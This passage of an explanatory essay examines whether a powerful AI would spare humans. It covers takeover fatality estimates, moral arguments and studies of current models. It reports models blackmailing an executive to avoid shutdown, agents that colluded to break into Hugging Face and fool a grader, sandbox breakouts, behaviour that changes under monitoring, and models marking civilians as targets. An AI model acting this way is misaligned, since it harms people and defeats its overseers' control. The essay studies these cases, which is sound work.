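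Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes a similar case in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) and compares several ways of sparing people. Preserving the Earth's environment would take the most resources, though probably still less than a billionth of what the AI has. Moving everyone into shelters and letting the oceans boil would take less. Scanning people's brains and running them as software may take the least, perhaps a trillionth or less. An AI that cared very slightly about people might therefore save them but still destroy nearly everything they know.

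He also lists cases in which slight care would fail even though acting on it would take few resources. One is an AI that values everything 1 percent less for each year it has to wait. A month's delay loses it almost a thousandth of what it wants, about fifty million times the loss in galaxies. (Greenblatt adds that impatient AIs are also less likely to attempt a takeover and more likely to accept a deal.) Another case is a race between AIs that cannot agree to slow down. An AI might also never get round to acting on its slight care, as people seldom act on tiny priorities unrelated to the rest of their work. For example, many people would give a penny to save a drowning beetle, but hardly anyone checks puddles for beetles after rain.

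The strongest objection in the discussion under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* is that a tiny share of a vast total is still vast. If preserving the Earth means giving up one galaxy, the AI loses a hundred billion stars, however many other galaxies it has. The commenter who raised this imagines valuing a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents, and says he would spend his whole fruit budget on peaches rather than put 1 percent of it toward apples. Another commenter calculated that the matter needed to keep one person comfortable for one second could, near the physical limits of computing, do about as much computation as all existing computers could in three billion years.

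The peach buyer resembles the first row of the table, while Greenblatt has the third row in mind. By slight care he means a willingness to spend a certain fraction of one's resources, however rich one is. He thinks people often have this kind of care, since even those with fairly utilitarian views would probably not kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy. One of his critics called it "bonkers" to expect this of a superintelligence, because insensitivity to scale is a human quirk that would severely impair a mind in other tasks. Greenblatt accepts that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would not keep people alive. Neither side has much evidence about which form an AI's care would take, and the small amount of resources needed to spare people reassures only those who expect something like the third row.

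An AI's care for humans might also be a rule it follows rather than an amount of concern. One participant in the discussion of Soares's post expects AIs that learn from human culture to respect other beings' boundaries, so they would never create humans but would leave existing ones alone. Such a rule would protect people despite any sacrifice it was likely to require of the AI. A critic of Greenblatt's notes considers the rule such a narrow target that if an AI were likely to have it, the alignment problem would be "90% solved". Greenblatt replies that humans acquired some of this respect without anyone aiming for it.

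### Caring in the right way

Soares accepts more of this than his post suggests. He thinks an AI is moderately likely to care a tiny bit about something like humans, but he expects it to replace them with an improved imitation, which he counts as killing them. He points out that humans who decided to preserve nature might well change it deeply, for example to end the suffering of wild animals.

He and Yudkowsky develop the point in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI will give people something only if it cares about them "in precisely the right way", and that this is a narrow target because preferences distort one another. A person who wants to preserve nature and also dislikes pain would remove the parasites that eat other animals alive. An AI that wanted to preserve people, along with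 a million other things, would probably change them too. The agent in the Bit Universe that valued a region rewrote it for the same reason.

They also reject the idea that an AI which behaves well 95 percent of the time is 95 percent good and will one day share its wealth accordingly. An AI might have several human-like drives, such as a version of curiosity, none of which require living people. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes illustrates this worry with someone who wants a pet and is content with a plush toy. An AI's wish for happy humans might likewise be satisfied by a substitute that is easier to provide.

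Yudkowsky and Soares give several examples of what might happen if an AI did spend a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish without safeguards, until someone wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever. It might build people a small world that satisfied their wishes for revenge as readily as their wishes for love. Or it might decide that nematodes are people too and build a paradise for them, as the more numerous species.

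These examples support the claim that slight care would rarely lead to a good future. They are much weaker support for extinction, since in several of them people live on in some form, and the AI that builds the small world clearly keeps them alive. Wanting people not to die is a simpler goal than wanting them to flourish and has fewer parts to get wrong, although an AI could still get it wrong by, for example, storing everyone as a recording that nobody ever plays. Yudkowsky and Soares expect deaths for a separate reason. They doubt that an AI would pick up such preferences at all, or keep them once it had reflected on its own mind.

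### How many people would die

Christiano told Soares that an AI takeover had roughly a 50 percent chance of killing billions of people. He also published *What’s the probability of a really bad outcome from AI?* in April 2023, estimating a 22 percent chance of a takeover and an 11 percent chance that most humans die because of one, which is again a ratio of one half.

He ranks an AI that doesn't care about people at all and kills them for their resources as less likely than war between AIs, killings by weak AIs, and AIs that want something other than the most resources in the long run. AIs in the last group might want the Earth in particular as a giant data centre, be too impatient to delay spreading into space, or "just not like humans very much". Indifference could still be present in the likelier cases, since an AI at war, a weak AI carrying out a threat and an AI that wants the Earth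 for a data centre could all give people zero weight. Of the motives he lists, only dislike of humans is hostility. He considers it least likely that a secure AI with no pressing use for the Earth would kill people for its resources.

Redwood Research published more detailed estimates by Greenblatt, who defines a takeover as AIs seizing effectively all power against their developers' intentions. If that happens, he expects about half of all people to die on average, and puts the chance of literal extinction at about 25 percent. He counts people as dead if an AI rewires them without their consent so thoroughly that they become someone else.

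To estimate the danger from industrial expansion, he starts with an 85 percent chance that AIs would have at least a small reason to keep people alive, from their own preferences or outside rewards. He gives a 20 percent chance that a small reason would fail because of impatience, competition or neglect. The chance that AIs have such a reason and it is enough is therefore 68 percent (0.85 × 0.8), which he rounds to 70. He then allows for AIs that care much more than slightly, which he considers 30 percent likely, and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly. This leaves about a 25 percent chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity and a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone. The rest of the extinction risk comes from killing during or soon after the takeover, at about 5 percent, and from AIs that actively want people dead, at 4 percent.

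An AI's slight care for people would do little to stop it from killing them during a takeover. When people are a serious threat, their instrumental value *b* to the AI is far below zero, and a care weight *w* of one billionth is too small to offset that. Greenblatt thinks only a strong wish to keep people alive would greatly reduce those deaths.

Greenblatt agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that if AIs with effectively all power neither cared about people nor had outside reasons to spare them, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industry. They disagree about how likely AIs are to lack both motives. Much of Greenblatt's optimism depends on outside rewards. After discussion with his readers, he estimated a 35 percent chance that AIs would care enough, without outside incentives, to use more than a ten-billionth of their resources to keep people alive. He estimated a 75 percent chance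 that trade with aliens, simulators and the like would give them an incentive to do so, provided that the AI takes such trades seriously and nobody offers more for another outcome. He also raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity to about 35 percent. A reader who finds those trades fanciful but otherwise accepts his reasoning should expect extinction to be considerably more likely than he does.

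Some readers were much more pessimistic. One put the chance of even slight care, from all sources, at no more than 10 to 15 percent, with only about 1 percent for preferences that the AI gets from training. Greenblatt was the participant in the discussion of Soares's post who cut his estimate for the death of more than 99 percent of people from 50 percent to about 20 percent. He had originally thought it two-thirds likely that an AI that killed so many would kill everyone. None of these numbers is based on an experiment, and he describes his notes as fairly low-effort. They are mainly useful for showing that people disagree much less about what an indifferent AI would do than about whether AIs will be indifferent and have no outside reason to spare people.

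### Moral reasons to care

A superintelligence might also start out indifferent and then work out that it shouldn't be. Dung (2024) examines two arguments for this conclusion in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* and rejects both.

The first argument is that intelligence and moral reasoning depend on each other, so nothing could be brilliant but morally blind. Dung sees the appeal, since a smarter person should be better at reasoning and learning in general, including reasoning about right and wrong. He cites Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis, though Werner Heisenberg was a striking exception. Dung replies that the argument rests on a misunderstanding of what it means for intelligence and goals to be independent. A historian can know exactly what medieval church law required on a fast day without following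 it. Likewise, an AI could be superb at moral reasoning and have no goal that gave it reason to act on its conclusions. The scientists are also a poor sample, because they all began with ordinary human sympathies, and intelligence may only have helped them apply those sympathies consistently.

The second argument combines moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, with moral internalism, the view that anyone who judges an act to be wrong is to some degree motivated not to do it. A superintelligence would presumably discover the moral facts and so be motivated to act on them. Dung thinks this misreads what internalism implies. On common versions of the view, other desires can outweigh the motivation, as Bostrom also pointed out. The motivation also comes only with a sincere moral judgment, which an AI does not make by merely predicting which acts people will call wrong. Even if the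 argument worked, it would show only that *w* is above zero, and people's survival would still depend on how much the AI cared and in what way.

Rendall and his co-authors add that philosophers do not agree that highly intelligent beings would converge on the same moral insights. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three ways in which greater intelligence might make an AI kinder. The AI might be kind because this serves its other goals, it might have a lasting disposition to be benevolent, or it might come to value human welfare for its own sake. They find each insufficient or unlikely unless designers deliberately bring it about.

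A more recent argument relies on how developers now build AI. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that an indifferent superintelligence is logically possible but considers it very unlikely if the system descends from language models. It argues that such a system would carry human values deep in its structure, and that complex systems tend toward cooperation. Cooperation, like trade, would last only while people had something to offer. The claim about human values is stronger, and experiments on current models can partly test it. But human values would be an uncertain protection, because many humans give no weight to the interests of weaker creatures they benefit from killing.

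Moral discovery might not favour humans. Pearce doubts that a benevolent superintelligence able to take the perspective of every being that feels would want "omnivorous killer apes" on the Earth in their present form. People kill tens of billions of land animals a year for food, and an AI that counted every creature's pain equally might conclude that the world would be better without people. It might give human lives real weight but find that the animals' suffering outweighed them, in which case its motive would be neither indifference nor hostility.

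### Negative weights

If *w* can be slightly above zero, it can also be slightly below. In that case, people are not protected by the fact that sparing them takes few resources, because an AI that dislikes them would want them dead even if it had no use for their resources. Slight hostility would matter most for people whom an indifferent AI would leave alone, such as the inhabitants of a barren island. An AI with a small negative weight might spend a trillionth of its resources on hunting them down.

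Greenblatt estimates an 8 percent chance that, after a takeover, AIs that actively want to kill people would cause many deaths. Training could produce this desire, because humans appear in it so prominently that an AI might acquire odd preferences about them in particular. But he thinks an AI that reflected on its goals would probably end up caring about something less specific than the condition of the people alive at the time.

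The other way he mentions is through threats. An AI might harm people, or threaten to, in order to extract something from another powerful being that cares about them. He expects this to produce outcomes worse than death, since a hostage is worth more alive. It also makes outside rewards look less comforting, because an AI could blackmail a being that would reward it for saving humanity.

A negative weight could lead to something worse than extinction. An AI that wanted people not to exist would kill them, but one that wanted them to suffer would need to keep them alive. An indifferent AI would keep people in misery only if their misery were useful. A weight slightly above zero could also be worse for people than zero, because an AI that wanted people alive but did not care how they lived could preserve them for ages in conditions that they would not choose over death.

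## Care, indifference and hostility in present AI systems

The paperclip maximizer has one goal and no other attitudes. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, instead begins by learning to predict the next word in an enormous collection of human writing, a stage called pretraining. To do that well, it has to learn how nurses comfort patients, how bullies talk and how murderous computers in films treat their crews. In post-training, its developer rewards it for answering like a helpful and considerate assistant. The finished system can produce both kind and cruel words, and neither is direct evidence of how much weight it gives human survival.

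In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on text about AIs affects how it behaves in the role of an AI. They trained four versions of a fairly small model on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One version got ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, including villains such as HAL 9000. The other two got ordinary text plus about 1 percent invented documents, which showed AIs in difficult situations behaving badly for one version and well for the other. Each version then answered questions that described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned. In one question, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own.

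| Training text | Misaligned choices on topics the invented documents covered | Misaligned choices on other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misbehaving AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would score 50 percent, so ordinary web text left only a slight preference for the acceptable action. Adding more stories of misbehaving AIs made little difference, but adding examples of good conduct made a large one, even on topics the examples did not cover. The advantage persisted after both models received identical post-training and an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The ordinary model still made the misaligned choice 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on examples of well-behaved AIs. Oddly,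 the model trained on extra stories of bad behaviour also did better than the ordinary one after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that a habit may be easier to correct in later training if the model has seen it often.

The questions mostly concern deception, power-seeking and resistance to correction. They test what a model expects an AI assistant to do, which is different from whether it values people. Still, the results are evidence against treating a trained model as a planner with no tendencies of its own until someone gives it a goal.

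### Models that talk of ruling people

The most openly hostile statements have come from models that researchers altered on purpose. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The examples did not mention humanity's future, but about a fifth of the model's answers to a selection of unrelated questions were misaligned, including statements that AIs should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the training requests explained that the insecure code was for a security class, so the code alone was not enough to cause it. The model seems to have learned something from the implied bad faith.

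In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice had the same effect, raising the share of misaligned answers from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B from zero to 40.7 percent. Pushing the model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty then lowered the share to between 21 and 24 percent. This direction was found before the harmful training and still worked afterward, so the training had evidently not reversed how the model represents honesty.

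A popular explanation is that a model contains many characters learned from human text, and narrow training brings out a nasty one. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that in the Qwen2.5 models this character already exists before post-training. Training on insecure code brought it out when the method adjusted relatively few parameters, but retraining the whole model on the same data moved the model away from the character.

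*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which researchers blocked, throughout a light training run, the direction of internal activity that corresponds to the character. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75 to 1.6 percent, while blocking a random direction left them at 4.4 percent. When researchers instead pushed a full training run away from the character, misaligned answers rose from about 24 to about 51 percent, apparently because training compensated for the push.

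The effect is also inconsistent and easy to mismeasure. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that it varies a good deal between questions, and that a model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicts which answers will be misaligned. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that seemed to recover after seeing only a few good examples, but much of this recovery reflected differences in the length of the training answers. After matching the lengths, the researchers could make the same model misaligned, repair it and make it misaligned again.

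A model that starts praising the enslavement of humans after some training on bad code, and can switch in and out of this behavior, seems more like it is playing a role than like it has a lasting preference for human extinction. This is only partly reassuring, because an AI that kept playing a villain while it had real power would do as much harm as a sincere one. The villain is also usually one who rules over humans, which requires keeping some of them alive.

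Criticism of people is even weaker evidence of hostility. In an experiment with 14 models, covered in Tech Times UK's *What Do AI Models Really Think of Humans?* (2026), 35 of 41 substantive answers complained that humans put group loyalty and approval above truth. People have long made the same complaint about each other, and the models learned from what people wrote.

### Blackmail in a made-up company

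In 2025 Anthropic, which makes Claude, tested whether models would harm people to reach a goal. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes the best-known test. Claude Opus 4 monitored the email of an invented company and discovered that an executive was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. In many runs, it threatened to reveal the affair.

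*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints passages from an Anthropic report on how AI models behaved in tests. Models from every major developer that Anthropic tested blackmailed people, leaked company secrets or did something similar at least occasionally. In an extreme test scenario, some models canceled an emergency alert and left an executive to die. Anthropic attributed these choices to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion, though at the time it knew of no such case outside a test.

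The model's reasons in these runs were instrumental, because the executive was in the way of its goal. Its conduct could mean that it gives people no weight, or that it gives them a small weight which its assigned goal overrides, and the tests cannot distinguish the two. The tests also gave the model a strong goal and a ready-made way of hurting someone at the same time, which ordinary work rarely does.

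A year later, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for the cause. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of plain conversations without tools. They argue that when the test gave the model an inbox and a dilemma, it treated the situation as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AIs in such stories tend to. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse in a related test when the AI in the scenario had a different name, apparently because it stopped acting as the character it was trained to be.

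They also trained models on fictional stories about AIs that behave well, none of them aimed at the blackmail test. Training on these stories and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports the company's conclusion that the behaviour came mainly from internet text portraying AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. The experiment does not quite establish this, because stories about well-behaved AIs might improve a model's behaviour whatever had made it misbehave. Tice and colleagues came closer to a direct test by removing text, but they removed sober discussion of AI as well as portrayals of villainous AI.

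If the models were imitating stories, the blackmail is weaker evidence for the old argument about instrumental goals than it first appears. Russell's coffee robot resists shutdown by calculation, and a cleverer robot would calculate better, whereas a model that copies fiction might stop resisting if given better examples. The two explanations can both be true, however, since fictional machines often resist shutdown for the same reasons Russell gives.

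Kutasov and colleagues then compared ways of teaching the model not to do it. Averaged over three tests, misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent after training on about 10,000 examples in which an AI turned down a similar temptation. Examples that also explained the AI's ethical reasons lowered it to about 3 percent, and a larger set of these lowered it to about 1 percent. Examples in which the AI advised a *user* who faced a moral dilemma worked as well with one twenty-eighth of the text. This matters for condition 1 because training on reasons carried over to situations it did not include, as one would hope of something like a value.

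Training on near-copies of a test generalized less well to other situations. After such training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Someone who compared only their blackmail scores would have thought the two models were about equally safe.

### An attack to find out how the marking worked

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skill of tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them, including the 700, found a way to send each other messages, which they were not supposed to be able to do. The nonprofit evaluator METR examined the agents' reasoning, with help from Redwood Research, in its *Brief independent investigation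 of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

The agents wanted a passing score. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and together they had already worked out what answer the test expected. But they believed a grader would read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. They hoped to use material stored at Hugging Face to learn how the grader worked and fool it. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answer they had.

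The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* gives the earlier account, that the agents broke in to steal solutions. METR's later findings put more emphasis on the marker. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the marker, 89 in solutions or the records of other agents' attempts, and 21 in helping fellow agents. The main motive was understanding or reaching the marker for about 60 agents, and solutions or records for about 30. An AI sorted the agents' motives and METR did not have time to check its work closely, so the exact figures are uncertain.

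The agents obtained private records and shared them with one another. Most of the agents involved stopped running early on July 12, for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. METR found no sign that the agents had discovered a general way to fool the marker by then.

Nothing in METR's account suggests that the agents were hostile to Hugging Face. They often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One withdrew, another declined to delete or restart the company's machines, and a third vetoed a plan to email a researcher under false pretences. These concerns seldom changed what an agent did. One agent dismissed them, saying that the task was impossible and "peers doing it". METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

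The agents were more generous to each other. They shared discoveries that did not improve their own scores, and some deliberately ended their own runs so that others could learn from the result, which a strong drive for self-preservation would have prevented. Some of these volunteers had concluded that they would fail anyway, but METR also quotes agents describing their help as altruistic. Whatever its cause, this behaviour shows that a system can act as though it cares about a group while giving little weight to people outside it. An AI civilization like this could treat its own members kindly and still meet condition 1.

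This incident resembles the builder and the anthill more closely than the blackmail tests do, because the company mattered to most of the agents only for what it held. But the harm was to property and privacy. METR and OpenAI agreed that the investigation would not cover whether the agents would have done something worse, or how training had produced their behaviour. The investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on an AI to read the records. OpenAI could also redact the report, although METR states that nothing important to its conclusions was removed except where noted.

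The case was not isolated. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

### What models give up for human lives

Incidents show how a system behaves when rules and goals conflict, but they seldom force it to choose between lives. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, put such choices to language models directly. They asked about outcomes involving different numbers of people, worked out what utilities would best explain the answers and fitted a curve for each group:

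*U*(*N*) = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*,

where *N* is the number of lives, and *a* and *b* are constants that describe the model's choices for that group. (This *b* has nothing to do with the instrumental value of humans.) An exchange rate follows from comparing two curves. Suppose *a* is 1 for two countries and *b* is higher by 0.69 for the second. Because ln 2 is about 0.69, the model treats one life in the second country as worth two in the first.

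GPT-4o's answers placed a much lower value on lives in the United States than on lives in China, and a lower value on lives in China than on lives in Pakistan. When asked directly, the same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's, in which case anyone relying on its description of its own values would be misled.

A model wholly indifferent to how many people lived would produce a flat curve, with *a* equal to zero. GPT-4o's choices instead suggest that human lives count for something, though unequally. This is about the closest present evidence comes to measuring the weight *w*, but it is still not very close, because the model gave up nothing by answering. The curve also cannot settle the earlier dispute about which form slight care would take. The researchers chose the logarithm, so citing it as evidence that an AI's concern for people has diminishing returns would be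 circular.

In November 2026, the evaluation firm Vals AI tested models on a task closer to a practical decision. It showed them computer-generated battlefield scenes and asked them to draw boxes around military targets. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 marked at least one target in 73 percent of its answers and Claude Opus 5.5 in 71 percent. Opus 5.5 also drew boxes around ambulances, medical staff and, in one scene, 14 civilians.

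The researchers then used satellite photographs of Minab in Iran, where a school stands beside a military compound. US missiles had reportedly struck the school that February, killing more than 150 people, mostly children. Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 69 percent of its answers, while OpenAI's three models never did. Anthropic called the results "not acceptable" and promised more safeguards.

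A model that marks an ambulance as a target may have misread the image, and one that marks soldiers on request may have been following instructions, so neither is evidence of malice. It is more telling that Claude Sonnet 5.5 marked targets in 82 percent of answers when the researchers claimed that the exercise was a video game, up from 36 percent. If it believed them, it had no reason to think lives were at risk. But the claim was false, and anyone can make it. When a model's care depends on its understanding of the situation, it protects people only to the extent that this understanding is accurate.

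### Better behaviour under suspicion

Developers publish safety findings for each new model in a system card, and the cards from 2026 are mostly reassuring. In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 behaved about as well in tests as the earlier Opus 4.8. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties. But by September, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents had made the company less certain.

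The newest card covers Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, one model released in November with two sets of safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested the model in more than 1,800 scenarios. Anthropic placed it in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and gave it tasks, most of which it could complete only by breaking out. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 21 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic again rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, though he disputed other parts of the company's assessment.

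A fall from 39 to 3 percent within half a year suggests that developers can change this kind of conduct quickly. It is weaker evidence about whether models care about people, because a model that gave people no weight but had learned to stay within its limits would score just as well as one that did so for people's sake.

The new model also said more often than any other recent Claude model that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic accepts that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a commentary on an earlier card, raises the same problem. It adds that researchers who read a model's written reasoning miss any reasoning the model does not write down, and that the AIs that help to grade Claude come largely from the same family, so they may share its blind spots. The commentary argues that some of the card's verdicts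 are more confident than the methods allow, but it does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

Models respond to being watched. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment by Manodeep Ray, Vivek Srivastava and colleagues on ten models, none of them among the newest. Each model faced everyday dilemmas under a rule that told it to set aside some value, such as sympathy. The researchers sometimes hinted that its answers might be monitored and sometimes that they would not be. Averaged over 32 values, how often a model obeyed the rule differed between the two hints by about 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model. Models with large differences often mentioned possible retraining when the researchers hinted at monitoring.

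People usually worry that an AI will act kind under observation and turn callous afterwards. Here the rule sometimes demanded the callousness, and a model that dropped it in private was going back to sympathy. The experiment is therefore a warning about tests in general, more than a sign of hidden hostility. (The wording of the rules also differed from value to value, so the researchers could not fully separate the two influences.)

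### From conduct to final goals

An AI system's statements about people, its treatment of them and its final goals can all differ. GPT-4o could deny ranking human lives even though its choices revealed a ranking. The agents that attacked Hugging Face described the attack as out of bounds and went ahead anyway. Actions are better evidence than statements, but they don't establish a system's final goals, because the same action can serve many different goals.

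In the inequality *w* + *b* > *c*, people's instrumental value *b* can hide the weight *w*. People own the computers that today's systems run on and can retrain or delete those systems, so an AI that understood its position would have strong instrumental reasons to treat people well, whether it cared about them or was indifferent. To isolate *w*, researchers would need a situation in which people were neither useful nor dangerous to the AI, and the AI knew it. They can describe that situation in a story, but a capable model may recognize it as fiction. A superintelligence that had met condition 3 would actually be in that situation.

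Harmful acts are also hard to interpret. A system might blackmail someone because it gives people's interests no weight, because it gives them less weight than its task, or because it is playing the part of a machine in a thriller. It may also lack final goals in the sense the argument requires. If changing only the AI's name in a scenario changes how it treats people, there may be no single weight that the model gives their interests.

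Developers trying to build a superintelligence may start from systems like these and train them much further, perhaps by rewarding success on long tasks. There is some evidence that care could survive such training. Kutasov and colleagues found that the improvements from their stories and documents persisted when they then trained the model by trial and error. The Hugging Face agents are a reason for doubt, since they kept pursuing a score well after they had recognized that what they were doing was wrong. Both findings come from systems that people could still switch off. A much more capable AI could reconsider its own values or face choices unlike anything in its training, and no present experiment shows whether its concern for people would grow, fade or turn into concern for something else.

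## Hostile-machine stories and public understanding

Language models may have learned how an AI misbehaves from stories about murderous computers. People have certainly learned from them what an AI catastrophe is supposed to look like, so anyone who explains the argument from indifference soon has to explain how it differs from a film. The usual answer is that machines in films hate people and real ones would not. Some fictional machines do hate people, but it is unclear whether the one in the most famous story does.

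### Skynet and AM

Skynet is the military computer behind the killer robots of the *Terminator* films. In the first film (1984), a soldier from the future explains that Skynet came to see all humans as a threat, not only those on the enemy's side, and decided within a microsecond to exterminate them. In the second film (1991), Skynet attacks because its operators, frightened when it becomes self-aware, try to shut it down. It fires nuclear missiles at Russia, knowing that Russia will fire back and kill its enemies in the United States.

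Skynet's attack is pre-emptive, and it requires no more hatred than Russell's coffee robot needs to press its button. People's instrumental value *b* to Skynet is far below zero, so it would attack even if it gave their survival a weight *w* of zero. Its later conduct mostly fits this reading too, since it hunts survivors who are fighting it and uses others for forced labour. Some of the sequels do make it sound bitter. In *Terminator Genisys* (2015), it complains that mankind only "pays lip service to peace."

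The robot assassin in the first *Terminator* film is colder. In James Cameron's treatment, a prose outline of the film, it kills women named Sarah Connor in phone book order, and the police assume they are looking for a maniac. Its target is the Sarah Connor who will give birth to the leader of the human resistance. Her protector tells her that it "doesn't feel pity or remorse or fear". The hatred in that scene comes from the protector, who Cameron says speaks of the machine with a mixture of respect and hatred.

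*Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019) has an even purer case, a killing that no longer serves anybody's purpose. The heroes have prevented the AI Skynet from ever existing, but a Terminator that Skynet had already sent into the past still follows its order and kills Sarah Connor's son.

People can fight Skynet, and in the first film's future they destroy its defences in 2029, so it never meets condition 3. A film needs a long struggle with an uncertain result, whereas the argument concerns an AI that people cannot stop. Skynet also attacks only after people threaten it. A viewer might reasonably conclude that the operators should not have tried to turn it off, but that restraint would not protect people from an AI that wanted their farmland.

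AM, the computer in Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), hates people. The United States, the Soviet Union and China each build a machine to run a world war, and the American one becomes conscious, absorbs the others and kills nearly everyone. It keeps five people alive and tortures them for more than a century, extending their lives and preventing them from killing themselves. Ellison explained its cruelty as frustration at having been given enormous powers and a mind but being unable to go anywhere or do anything with them. Two of the captives eventually kill the other three, and then one of the two kills the other. AM can't bring the dead back, so it turns its rage on the last survivor and reshapes him into a soft, slow creature that cannot harm itself.

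An indifferent AI would have had no reason to keep those five alive, so they would have died with everyone else. The three machines differ most clearly in what would change their behaviour.

| | If people posed no threat to it | If people had nothing it could use |
|---|---|---|
| Skynet | It would probably not have attacked | It would still attack |
| AM | It would still torture them | It would still torture them |
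| Paperclip maximizer | It would still take their land and materials | It would leave them alone, unless they were a threat |

### Malice, consciousness, bodies and rebellion

The most familiar correction is that the danger doesn't require malice. AISafety.info's *Is the worry that AI will become malevolent or conscious?* says an AI would probably kill people for reasons that are "not personal", as people kill insects without strong feelings about them. It calls malevolence less central than indifference, which is careful wording because an AI might still dislike people.

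Many people also think a machine would have to be conscious to wipe out humanity. TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* argues that a language model cannot decide to do so because it has no mind and so cannot decide anything. It describes the attack on Hugging Face as a simulation of thought that copied hacker games, and calls the attack extremely bad. But if a simulation of thought can break into a company, lacking a mind does not limit the damage a system can do, though it is a reason to describe the system's actions in different words.

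Films encourage people to link an AI's danger to consciousness by making several changes happen at once. Skynet becomes self-aware on a particular night and gains a will of its own and a plan for war at the same time. AISafety.info separates the changes that worry researchers. A new system might be far more capable than its predecessor, pursue goals in the world without waiting for questions, or know a good deal about what it is and who trains it. An AI that had only been pretending to share people's goals might also stop pretending once it could seize power. None of these changes obviously requires conscious experience, and there is no reason to expect them all on the same day. Consciousness could still matter for how people ought to treat an AI.

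The third confusion is the belief that a dangerous AI would need a robot body. The sociologist Ellis Cashmore, writing in the magazine Fair Observer in October 2026, thinks it would not (Cashmore (2026), in *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*). The science writer Kristen French, quoted by PJ Media, points out that computer networks already run power grids, factories, supply chains and laboratory equipment. In the films, Skynet rarely appears on screen, and it kills three billion people with ordinary missiles before it needs any humanoid robots. The belief has some basis, though, because an AI that killed everyone would still need machines to replace human workers, even if it had no arms and legs of its own.

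Finally, people imagine a machine that rebels against its programming, but a robot that stops someone from switching it off so that it can fetch the coffee is following its program exactly. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, made this point on a podcast with a version of Russell's example (Greenberg (2023), in *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?*).

That explanation suits an old-fashioned program better than a modern one, as Leahy went on to say. Nobody writes out the rules of a neural network, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, so it has no list of instructions to obey or defy. Developers train it until it behaves well on the examples they try, and they understand little of what goes on inside. The training can produce something other than what they wanted. The host, Spencer Greenberg, asked whether a really intelligent AI wouldn't know what people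 meant by "get me a coffee". Leahy replied that it probably would, but that understanding what people want is different from caring about it.

Even people who understand this go back to describing AI as a villain. In the same interview, Leahy described a fleet of AIs told to make money as "super-smart" sociopaths without mercy or fear. He meant that no scruple would hold them back, but a sociopath is a person, so a listener who pictures one is again imagining a human enemy.

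### What studies of the public have measured

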